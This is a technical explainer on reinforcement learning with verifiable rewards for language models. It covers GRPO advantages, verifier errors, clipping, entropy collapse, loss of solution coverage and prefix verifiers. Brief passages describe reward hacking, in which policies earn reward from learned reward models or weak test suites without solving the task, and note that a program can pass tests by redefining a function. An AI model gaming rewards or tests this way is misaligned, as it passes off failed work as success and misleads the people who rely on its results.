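# Exploration in reinforcement learning for language models with compilers, solvers and other automatic verifiers

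## Training a language model on answers a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts at the same task. A compiler, test suite, proof checker or simple answer matcher marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the right ones more likely. Kyars's *What is RLVR?*, the opening of a 2026 reference book on the method, lists the main sources of reward as math, code, proofs, tools and agent environments (settings in which a model acts over many steps).

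The algorithm can reinforce only what the model writes. If a task is so hard that none of the model's attempts is correct, there is nothing to reinforce. Progress therefore depends on exploration, which here means producing correct attempts that the model still rarely makes.

### From next-token probabilities to a reward

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each possible next token a probability. Software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the process until the response is complete. (Nathan Lambert describes this loop in *Lecture 1* of a course on training language models.) Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different responses.

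In reinforcement learning, the language model is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The base model is the model before this training begins. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy. The verifier determines whether a rollout is correct, and the reward is the resulting number, usually 1 if the rollout is correct and 0 if not. For competition programming problems, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a compiler and a set of predefined test cases as the verifier in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

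The term RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. Earlier reinforcement learning from human feedback used a second neural network, called the reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer. The algorithms stay the same, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* notes.

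Those algorithms need a rule for turning rewards into changes in the model's parameters. For any rollout, the algorithm can compute the direction of parameter change that makes the rollout more likely. It then multiplies that direction by a number. A positive number makes the rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a number of greater magnitude makes a larger change.

The algorithm uses the advantage as that number. The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, which is the reward an average attempt at the same prompt would earn. Using the reward alone would be noisier, and a pass on a task the model nearly always solves would count as much as a pass on one it has almost never solved. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected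 value.

Methods differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains another network of about the policy's size to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and takes the group's average reward as the baseline. For rollout i, with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

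Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in the rollout gets this same advantage. If only the last line of a program is wrong, training also makes all the correct lines before it less likely.

### One group of eight attempts

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The verifier runs three tests: for [3, 1, 2] the function must return 2, for [5, 9] it must return 5, and for [4, 4, 1] it must return 1. An attempt earns 1 if it passes all three and 0 otherwise. The policy produces these eight attempts:

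| Attempt | What the program does | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorts the list, takes the second item from the end | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| 2 | Removes duplicates, sorts, takes the second item from the end | 1 | +1.73 | +0.75 |
| 3 | Same method as attempt 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| 4 | Takes the second item without sorting | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |
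| 5 | Removes duplicates, sorts, takes the second-smallest | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| 6 | Goes through the list once, keeping the two largest distinct values | 1 | +1.73 | +0.75 |
| 7 | Does not run, because of a syntax error | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Same method as attempt 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |

Two of the eight attempts pass, so the mean reward is 0.25. Each pass is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives that the standard deviation is √((k/N)(1 − k/N)) when k of N rewards are 1, which here gives √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = 1.73 for the passes and −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58 for the failures. The eight advantages add up to zero. Because the reward is all-or-nothing, attempt 1, which fails a single test, gets the same advantage as attempt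 7, which does not run.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation, a choice that directly affects the advantage given to rare successes. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues against dividing because it gives extra weight to questions where nearly all attempts get the same verdict. It proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that uses the plain difference in the last column. If only one of the eight attempts had passed, its advantage would be 2.65 with the division and 0.88 without it.

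*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, objects more strongly, claiming that GRPO puts the most emphasis on nearly decided groups and very little on evenly split ones. This is not true of the group as a whole. In a group of eight, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 5.3 with one pass and 8 with four. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the totals are 1.75 and 4. Dividing therefore narrows the relative gap between lopsided and even groups but does not reverse it. The extra weight on lopsided groups is also not clearly a fault. Lambert points out that removing the division gives less weight to hard prompts on which only a few samples succeed, and those successes may be a strong training signal.

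### When a verifier is right

The three tests form a deterministic verifier because they apply fixed rules and give the same program the same verdict every time. A second language model acting as judge would not qualify, since it follows no fixed rules and its verdict may change between runs. A deterministic verifier can still be wrong, and it will repeat the same error each time it checks the same program. A verifier is sound if it accepts only correct attempts, and complete if it accepts every correct attempt.

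Without the third test, the suite is no longer sound. Attempts 1, 3 and 8 mishandle repeated numbers, but neither of the remaining tests contains a repeat, so all three now pass. Five of the eight rewards are 1, the mean is 0.625, and all five passing programs get an advantage of +0.77, including the three faulty ones, which previously got −0.58. Training would then make the faulty method more common. Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

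Real test suites accept some wrong programs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) expanded the tests for HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, by a factor of 80. Measured success with a single attempt fell by as much as 19.3%, because the added tests caught errors in programs that had passed the original ones.

Answer matchers for mathematics tend to fail in the other direction, by rejecting correct answers. If the reference answer is 0.5 and the model writes 1/2, a matcher that compares the two strings rejects the answer, so it is not complete. Layout alone can cause a rejection. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deliberately built a matcher that gave reward 0 to any answer inside a common LaTeX marker for displayed formulas, even when the answer was correct. In a large collection of real math problems, *TinyV* (2025) found that differences of language,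 formatting and notation were the most frequent causes of wrongful rejection. The rate of wrongful rejection depends heavily on configuration. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of popular math checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

If the verifier wrongly rejects an attempt while others in the group pass, the rejected attempt gets a negative advantage, and training pushes the policy away from a correct solution. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes this as penalizing the policy for behavior that deserved the reward.

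### From advantages to a changed model

With the advantages in hand, the algorithm updates the parameters, commonly in one to four steps per batch of rollouts. After the first step the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the attempts. GRPO, like PPO, keeps track of the difference with a ratio ρ for each token: the token's probability under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. For each token the algorithm then maximizes

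min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here A is the advantage, and clip holds the ratio between the two limits. The setting ε fixes how wide those limits are.

Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token in attempt 2 had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it. Its advantage is positive, so the update raises its probability. Once that probability passes 0.12, the expression becomes constant and the token contributes no further gradient. If the attempt had failed, the token would stop contributing once its probability fell below 0.08. Clipping does not limit corrections, so if other updates have made a token from a successful attempt less likely, the full upward gradient still applies.

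Because the cap is proportional, rare tokens can gain only a little probability in each update. Under a 20% cap, a token with probability 0.001 stops being reinforced once it reaches 0.0012. Lambert warns that clipping can keep a model from learning key reasoning steps to which it first assigns low probability. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains math models that use tools, uses a looser upper limit called Clip-Higher to help such tokens. In the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues set the clipping parameter ε to 10. They report that low values cut off the gradient for many tokens, while high values may make training unstable.

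The full GRPO objective averages the clipped expression over the tokens of each attempt and then over the group. Because the first average divides by the attempt's length, wrong answers receive a smaller penalty per token when they are longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this partly explains why responses grow longer during training. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by length.

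The objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model (Lambert, *Lecture 10*), typically a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence for each token as x − ln x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current policy's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the policy has doubled a token's probability, x is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19, so the penalty is about 0.008 with the paper's β of 0.04. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues used a β of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to limit drift over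 the whole run.

Many projects now omit the KL penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, which is one reason to keep the policy close to its starting point. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that a rule-based verifier removes this concern, and *AgentMath* omits the penalty to leave more room for exploration. The argument holds only to the extent that the verifier is reliable, because a policy that moves far from its starting point may begin to produce wrong answers that a test suite misses.

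### From DeepSeekMath to the training runs of 2026

DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, scored the attempts with a learned reward model instead of a verifier. Training used about 144,000 math questions, with 64 attempts at each. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

DeepSeek-R1 made the larger change in January 2025. For reasoning tasks, Guo and colleagues replaced learned reward models with fixed rules because they had found the learned models open to reward hacking, in which a policy earns the reward without doing the intended task. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without first training it on worked examples from people. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 steps, the model's average single-attempt score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics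 Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

That run comes to about 5.3 million attempts. Reflection AI's Beam went through more than 100 million, according to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a December 2026 lecture (Lambert, 2026). *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) describes Beam as a 501-billion-parameter model and the company's first open release. Lambert also compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, the initial training on very large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1, more than 1.7 times as many for Beam, and about four times as many for Inkling 2 Small, a November 2026 model from Thinking Machines. Lambert had to estimate the ratio for Inkling 2 Small because Thinking Machines did not give the number of processors it used for pretraining.

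Lambert says that large runs now use more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks at a time and draw on about a million environments. As recently as June 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small, especially compared with pretraining. The firm's estimates, which Lambert reproduces, show post-training and reinforcement learning rising from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The post-training shares include methods other than RLVR. GPU-hours also exaggerate the shift somewhat, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time sampling, so its share of the arithmetic is smaller.

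### Exploration and how to measure it

All this sampling helps only if it produces some solutions that the policy does not already produce routinely. A language model exploits when it relies on an approach that already earns reward, and explores when it tries approaches that have earned little or nothing so far but may turn out better. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an algorithmic problem. A model can use exhaustive search, which is familiar but scales poorly to large inputs, or it can keep refining a dynamic programming solution, which stores and reuses the answers to smaller subproblems, even though its first versions fail the tests. The GRPO formula does not favor the second option, because a failed attempt at dynamic programming gets the same negative advantage as any other failure in its group.

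In the basic method, exploration comes only from the randomness of sampling. Token entropy measures that randomness at each step. It is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all possible next tokens, where p is each token's probability. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit. If one has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is 0.08 bits, and nearly every attempt will continue with the same token. High token entropy doesn't guarantee useful variety. For example, a model that gives two variable names similar probabilities has high entropy at that point, but the choice doesn't change what the program does.

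Another common measure, pass@k, looks at results: it is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced HumanEval, shows a problem that its Codex model solved with probability 0.005 per attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is 3.9% with eight attempts and 39% with 100. Across HumanEval, the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 72.3% with 100. For many problems, then, the model could write a correct program but rarely did so on a single attempt.

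In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula biases the result. The OpenAI paper instead samples n attempts, counts the c correct ones and calculates the probability that k of the n attempts, chosen at random, include at least one correct attempt. This probability is 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the eight attempts in the table, two of which are correct, this gives 0.79 at k = 4, while the simple formula with p = 0.25 gives 0.68.

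The best sampling temperature depends on k, the number of attempts. Raising the temperature flattens the next-token probabilities. For a 679-million-parameter version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100, probably because samples varied more at the higher temperature. During training, the relevant k is the group size. On the problem with p = 0.005, a group of eight has a 96% chance of containing no correct attempt, in which case every advantage is zero.

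## Why repeated sampling stops finding new solutions

Larger groups are less likely to consist entirely of failures, but they take more compute and solve only part of the difficulty. Training can stall because the attempts in each group are all right or all wrong, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. It can also stall because the policy concentrates on one way of solving a problem and gives up others that work just as well.

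### Groups with no contrast

Let p be the probability that a single attempt passes, and G the number of attempts in a group. If the attempts are independent, all of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The probability that the group contains at least one pass and one failure is therefore

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Only mixed groups produce advantages other than zero.

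| Pass rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 | G = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 40.1% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% | 99.4% |
| 0.125 | 65.6% | 88.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With p = 0.001 and groups of 16, the algorithm has to sample about 63 groups on average, or roughly 1,000 attempts, to get a usable one. The formula is symmetric, so a problem with a pass rate of 0.999 produces just as many useless groups. Those all-pass groups waste computation, but the policy has little left to learn from such problems, so all-fail groups are the obstacle to exploration.

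Hard problems also teach slowly on average, even after counting the occasional mixed group. Suppose an update can change only one number, the log-odds of passing, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A passing attempt has advantage 1 − p and pushes the log-odds up with a force of (1 − p)². A failing attempt has advantage −p. Making that failure less likely also pushes the log-odds up, with a force of p². Weighting each push by how often it occurs gives

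p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This average push is 0.25 when the policy's pass rate p is 0.5, about 0.01 at p = 0.01 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001. A problem that the policy solves once in 1,000 attempts therefore pushes the model 250 times more weakly than one it solves half the time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight, but with groups of 16 the push is still about 125 times weaker.

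### What dropping uniform groups saves

A common response is to discard the useless groups, those in which all attempts pass or all fail. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a version called dynamic sampling, which keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. Without this rule, fewer prompts contribute to each update as the policy improves, because more groups pass completely, and the updates become noisier.

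In ByteDance's experiments, adding the rule raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any of five changes to the basic GRPO setup, but the rule was added last, so part of the gain may depend on the other four. *DAPO* reports that the rule had little effect on total training time, because the longest responses mostly determine how long generation takes and the model needed fewer steps to reach the same score.

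That saving depends on the system. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), the report on a multimodal model for business use, describes a refined form of dynamic sampling that cut average sampling time by 44% and time per training step by 53%. Plain oversampling had evidently been slow on that system.

Filtering selects which groups reach the update after the policy has generated them, so it cannot make the policy produce a correct attempt. At p = 0.001, all 16 attempts in a group fail 98.4% of the time, and the filter discards the group. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) objects that a policy may never learn to solve hard prompts if training systematically drops them for lack of a success.

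Xiong and colleagues also show that the model can solve many of these prompts when given more attempts. On a set of math problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered 26.5% correctly with one attempt and 81.3% correctly at least once in 256 attempts. They conclude that the missing signal often results from small groups and not from a limit of the model. This conclusion is reasonable for most of the set, though the other 18.7% of problems would have yielded an all-fail group even at G = 256.

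Their remedy is to sample some prompts more than others. One version keeps sampling a prompt until it has collected a set number of correct responses. Another estimates each prompt's pass rate p during training and gives the prompt a number of samples proportional to 1/√p, within fixed limits. With the same total sampling budget, training converged up to twice as fast as with GRPO. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) changes the update instead, giving extra weight to the correct responses that dynamic sampling finds on hard prompts. With either approach, a prompt with p = 0.001 still needs 1,000 attempts on average for each success.

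### How one correct method crowds out another

Now suppose successes are common. A problem has two methods that always work, A and B. The policy uses A in 30% of its attempts, B in 5%, and methods that fail in the other 65%.

A language model assigns each option a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive how a basic policy-gradient update changes these scores in a simplified policy that has a separate score for each option:

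change in score = learning rate × probability of the option × its advantage

The probability appears in the formula because an option earns reinforcement only when the policy samples it. A and B have the same advantage, 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, but the policy samples A six times as often. A's score therefore rises six times as much as B's. Repeating the update with a learning rate of 1 gives these probabilities:

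| Updates | Method A (correct) | Method B (correct) | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 5.0% | 65.0% |
| 1 | 39.0% | 5.5% | 55.4% |
| 3 | 60.4% | 5.8% | 33.8% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 5.2% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 3.7% | 7.6% |

At first B becomes more likely, because training shifts probability from wrong attempts to both correct methods. As wrong attempts become rare, A's further gains come partly from B. After ten updates the policy passes 92% of the time but uses B less often than before training, even though B has never failed. A was six times as likely as B at the start and is now 24 times as likely.

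Real training uses small samples, which puts B at a further disadvantage. A method with a 5% probability is missing from 44% of groups of 16 attempts, and it gets no reinforcement from those groups, while A usually does. Once nearly every attempt passes, most groups contain only passing attempts, so their advantages are zero and the reward does nothing to make B more likely again.

A language model is more complicated than a list of separate scores because changing one parameter affects many tokens. Experiments are needed to show whether this kind of concentration happens in practice and how much it matters.

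### Entropy collapse

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on math and coding problems. Token entropy fell steeply at the start of every run and kept falling toward zero. All-fail groups cannot explain this fall, because groups whose responses all passed or all failed were discarded. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. More than 93% of the gain in accuracy had come by step 800. *DAPO* describes the same collapse in its early GRPO runs, where the responses in some groups became almost identical.

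In the runs of Cui and colleagues, one equation with two fitted constants described the relation between entropy H and validation accuracy R:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data, but they stayed the same when the researchers switched between three reinforcement learning algorithms. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, but the gains shrink. A small drop in entropy near H = 1 raises accuracy 2.7 times as much as an equal drop near zero. Entropy cannot go below zero, so the highest accuracy the equation allows is b − a. Cui and colleagues used only the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in math and 1.2 in coding.

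Their explanation follows from the rule for the scores. Entropy falls when tokens that the policy already favors have high advantages, and rises when a rare token has a high advantage. Early in training, the model's confident choices tend to be right, so entropy mostly falls. A small minority of tokens causes most of this drop. When the researchers limited the updates on these tokens, entropy stayed higher, and the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model on seven math benchmarks rose from 45.8% to 52.2%.

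The evidence does not support reading the equation as a law that accuracy can rise only if entropy falls. Accuracy rose and entropy fell together as training went on, and a smooth curve will often fit two quantities that both change steadily over time. Cui and colleagues note that other models and training data have shown different patterns, and they do not claim that the relation is universal.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by keeping entropy from falling. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its level at the start of training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising without a loss of entropy and ended at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for a plain GRPO run in which entropy fell to 0.02.

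Higher entropy did not reliably bring better results either. Across five math benchmarks, the model with the bonus averaged 45.4% and the plain GRPO model 45.0%, but on coding and instruction-following tests the model with the bonus averaged 18.0% and the plain model 21.1%. During training, entropy had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on one coding benchmark (−0.89) and a positive correlation with accuracy on an instruction-following benchmark (0.63), while most of the other correlations were weak. *What Broke & Why* similarly reports that low entropy accompanied useful sharpening in some runs, and that in another run entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated without a trend.

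Jin and colleagues confirmed that the entropy collapse comes from rewarding successes. They trained one model only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and another only on tokens with zero or negative advantages. Entropy ended at 0.015 in the first and 0.88 in the second. This fits the example of methods A and B, where rewarding successes favors whatever the policy samples most. Punishing failures tends to spread probability over the alternatives. But both models had worse average math accuracy than one trained with ordinary GRPO, so leaving out the rewards for success doesn't solve the problem.

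### Counting the solutions that disappear

Token entropy cannot show which solutions a policy has stopped finding. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) counted them directly using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers, each exactly once, to reach a target. A solver can list every valid solution to a Countdown puzzle, which is impossible for most math problems.

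Zhou and Li define coverage as the share of these solutions that the model finds in 320 attempts. They also group solutions into families by their first number and first operation. For example, with the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, the solutions 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 both belong to the family that starts with "4 ×".

The study examined two training runs on models with 3 billion parameters. The first was its own PPO run, with one attempt per prompt. The second was someone else's GRPO run, evaluated from its published checkpoints. The test sets had 150 and 135 problems.

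| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

Coverage fell by 67% from its peak at step 50 in the PPO run and by 43% in the GRPO run, while single-attempt accuracy rose. (Zhou and Li describe the PPO gain from step 50 as more than fiftyfold, but it is 5.6-fold by their own figures.) The untrained model covered only 9.7% of solutions, mostly because it seldom wrote an answer in the required format. Training first widened the range of solutions and then narrowed it almost to where it had been. The drop in pass@256 is also relevant to the wider dispute over whether such training adds new abilities, though results from one puzzle cannot settle it.

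Coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286 even on the 58 problems that the PPO model solved at both steps, so the loss of harder problems does not explain the whole decline. More sampling recovered almost none of the missing solutions. In a separate test of 1,024 attempts per problem, 336 of the 337 families absent from the first 512 attempts were also absent from the second 512. Raising the temperature helped a little, but the best of 20 sampling settings reached a coverage of only 0.194, far below the peak, and lowered single-attempt accuracy.

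To find which parts of the solutions had become unlikely, Zhou and Li took valid solutions written by the solver and measured the probability of each token early and late in training. In the PPO run, the log-probability of tokens before the first arithmetic operator fell by an average of 4.50 nats (natural-log units), making them about 90 times less likely. Later tokens lost 0.28 nats each, a sixteenth as much. In the GRPO run, the losses were 8.08 and 0.71 nats per token, a ratio of 11. The opening is much shorter than the rest, so the gap is smaller when the losses are summed over each segment. In the PPO run, the opening lost 8.5 nats in total and the rest lost 3.1, so the opening accounted for about 73% of the loss.

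The policy might have stopped starting these solutions or lost the ability to finish them. To tell these apart, Zhou and Li wrote the opening for the model, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let it continue. At the end of the PPO run, the model completed a valid solution in the chosen family at a rate of 0.018 without the opening and 0.212 with it. In the GRPO run, the rate rose less, from 0.104 to 0.188.

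Part of this increase is automatic, because a model given an opening no longer has to choose it. But only 7% of the possible calculations after the supplied PPO openings reach the target, so a rate of 21% requires some skill. With the same kind of opening, the PPO model had reached only 11.3% at step 50, so it became better at finishing these solutions even as it stopped starting them on its own. In the GRPO run, however, supplying an opening reduced the chance of reaching *any* valid solution from 43.4% to 35.4%, because it steered the model away from the routes it was best at completing.

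Zhou and Li report that the policy loses breadth because it stops starting certain solutions, not because it can no longer finish them. This holds best for solutions the policy once used fairly often. They identified 28 families of solutions that had at least a 5% share at step 50 and never appeared in 320 attempts at step 275. When given the opening, the late PPO model completed 52.9% of attempts in these families. In a wider set of 276 families that it never used, it completed 8.7%, so getting started is not the only difficulty for many rare solutions.

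The narrowing also appears in ordinary math problems. Zhou and Li could not list every solution to these problems, so they compared the first calculation in each attempt. Across six benchmarks, the entropy of that calculation was 30% lower after RLVR in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 41% lower in a 14-billion-parameter one. On one word problem about baking cookies, the smaller base model reached the right answer by working backward from the final number in ten of 64 attempts. After training, none of its 64 attempts reached the answer that way, though it still solved the problem.

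Some training runs avoid most of this loss. OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, went through supervised training and preference training before RLVR. Its single-attempt accuracy rose from 44.7% after the supervised stage to 61.3% after RLVR, while the entropy of its first calculation fell only from 1.19 to 1.14 nats. A varied starting point may help, but it is not enough by itself. Zhou and Li taught a Countdown model up to four different solutions per problem, which gave it a coverage of 0.709, then trained it with GRPO for 500 steps. Its token entropy averaged only 0.085 nats over the last 100 updates.

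## How compilers, solvers and proof checkers narrow the search

When a test suite is the only verifier, a policy that rarely solves a problem has to generate every failed attempt in full. Some verifiers can reject an attempt partway through, which also rules out every other attempt that begins the same way. Whether a verifier can do this depends on what it can determine about an incomplete attempt, which has little to do with how strictly it checks a complete one.

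### What each verifier establishes

A parser checks that a text follows the grammar of a language. A type checker checks that a program applies each operation to the right kind of value, for example that it never divides a word by a number. Compilers for statically typed languages run both checks before they translate a program. A test suite checks a program's behavior, but only on the inputs it includes.

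An SMT-based program verifier such as Dafny checks a program for all inputs at once. The programmer writes a specification next to the code, and Dafny turns the claim that the code meets it into logical formulas. These are checked by an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about numbers, arrays and similar objects can be satisfied. An optimization solver searches for the values that best meet a goal under a set of constraints, such as the lowest delivery cost for a fleet of trucks with limited capacity. A proof kernel is the small, trusted core of a proof assistant such as Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

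| Verifier | What acceptance establishes | What it leaves open | Can it judge unfinished work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | The text follows the grammar | Types and behavior | Yes, with a version built for partial text |
| Type checker | Each operation gets values of a suitable type | Whether the program does the task | In part; versions for partial programs may reject valid code |
| Test suite | The outputs are right on the tested inputs | All other inputs | No, because the program has to run |
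| SMT-based program verifier | The code meets its specification on every input | Whether the specification describes the task | Piece by piece; it can check one finished function while others are missing |
| Optimization solver | The values satisfy the constraints and, if the solver reports an optimum, no others do better | Whether the goal and constraints describe the real problem | Yes for a partial set of values, no for a half-written model |
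| Proof kernel | The proof establishes the formal statement, given the axioms | Whether the statement means what its author intended | The kernel checks finished proofs; the rest of Lean checks single steps and shows what remains to be proved |

A verifier can reject correct work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that a model working in Dafny mostly writes annotations that guide the solver. Without the right annotations, a correct program can fail the check. Some training methods turn a solver's diagnostics into partial rewards, but the basic method uses only the final verdict.

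### Rejecting an attempt before it is finished

A test suite is an outcome verifier, which checks only finished attempts. It can reject 1,000 programs that share the same mistaken first line without stopping the sampler from writing that line again. A prefix verifier checks an unfinished attempt and determines whether any continuation would make it correct. If none would, the sampler can rule out every attempt that begins that way.

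Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, worked out how much this can reduce the expected number of requests to a generator that supplies one token per request. The task is to produce a string that satisfies a constraint and that the generator could have written. Calls to the verifier are not counted.

In the simplest example, the only acceptable string consists of D zeros, and the generator produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. With an outcome verifier, each complete string takes D draws and has a 1 in 2^D chance of being correct, so the expected number of draws is 2^D × D. With a prefix verifier, the sampler checks each symbol as it arrives and draws again if the symbol is 1, which takes an average of two draws per position, or 2D in all.

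For D = 20, the outcome verifier needs 20 × 1,048,576 = 20,971,520 requests, and the prefix verifier needs 40. A GRPO group of 512 attempts would have only a 0.05% chance of containing the correct string. The prefix verifier needs far fewer requests because the sampler can keep the part it already has right. Once the first ten zeros are in place, it moves on to the eleventh instead of starting again from the beginning, as it would with only an outcome verifier.

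Botta and colleagues also give a lower bound for a harder task. A string of D zeros and ones is acceptable if it contains an even number of ones. The generator picks the first D − 1 symbols at random, then chooses the last to make the number of ones odd, except after one secret sequence, when it makes the number even. Only that sequence leads to an acceptable string, and each wrong guess rules out only the sequence guessed.

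They state that any method without a prefix verifier needs at least 2^(D−1) requests on average, or 524,288 for D = 20. This bound is too high by a factor of about two, because a search that tries the sequences in random order finds the secret halfway through on average. The number of requests still doubles with each added symbol.

However, a prefix verifier for this constraint would not help. Any unfinished string can still end up with an even number of ones, so the verifier would accept them all. To be useful, it would also need information about what the generator can produce.

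Another of their proofs uses the knapsack problem of choosing items whose weights add up to an exact total. Checking a finished selection is easy, but finding one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A perfect prefix verifier would have to determine whether the items chosen so far can still lead to the right total, which is another knapsack problem, so the difficulty moves from the generator to the verifier.

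The drop from 20,971,520 requests to 40 therefore assumes a verifier that is always right and takes no compute to run. Even such a verifier would determine only whether a correct completion exists, and the policy might be very unlikely to write one. In Python, for example, a later definition of a function replaces an earlier one, so a model that has written a faulty function can still pass the tests by redefining it correctly below. A perfect prefix verifier for those tests would therefore reject very little.

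A trained verifier can be used where no exact prefix verifier is available. Botta and colleagues trained a small classifier to spot errors in the unfinished output of CodeLlama, a code-writing model, and had the sampler go back a few tokens whenever the classifier flagged an error. CodeLlama had to write test cases for a function that appends an item to a list. The share of requested test cases that were both correct and distinct rose from 66.0% to 71.4%, compared with 66.3% when the classifier answered at random. The gain is uncertain because the 66.0% figure has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points.

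The same approach did better on strings of nested brackets, where the rules are simple and exact. On 10,000 unfamiliar openings, it reduced the number of wrong completions from 240 to 179.

### Checking types while the model writes

Programming languages have exact rules too, but an ordinary compiler cannot serve as a prefix verifier, because it reports an error on half a function even when the function could be validly completed. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) presents a checker for partial programs in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. The paper uses it for constrained decoding, which tests each token before adding it to the text. If a token would make a valid program impossible, the decoder sets its probability to zero and draws another.

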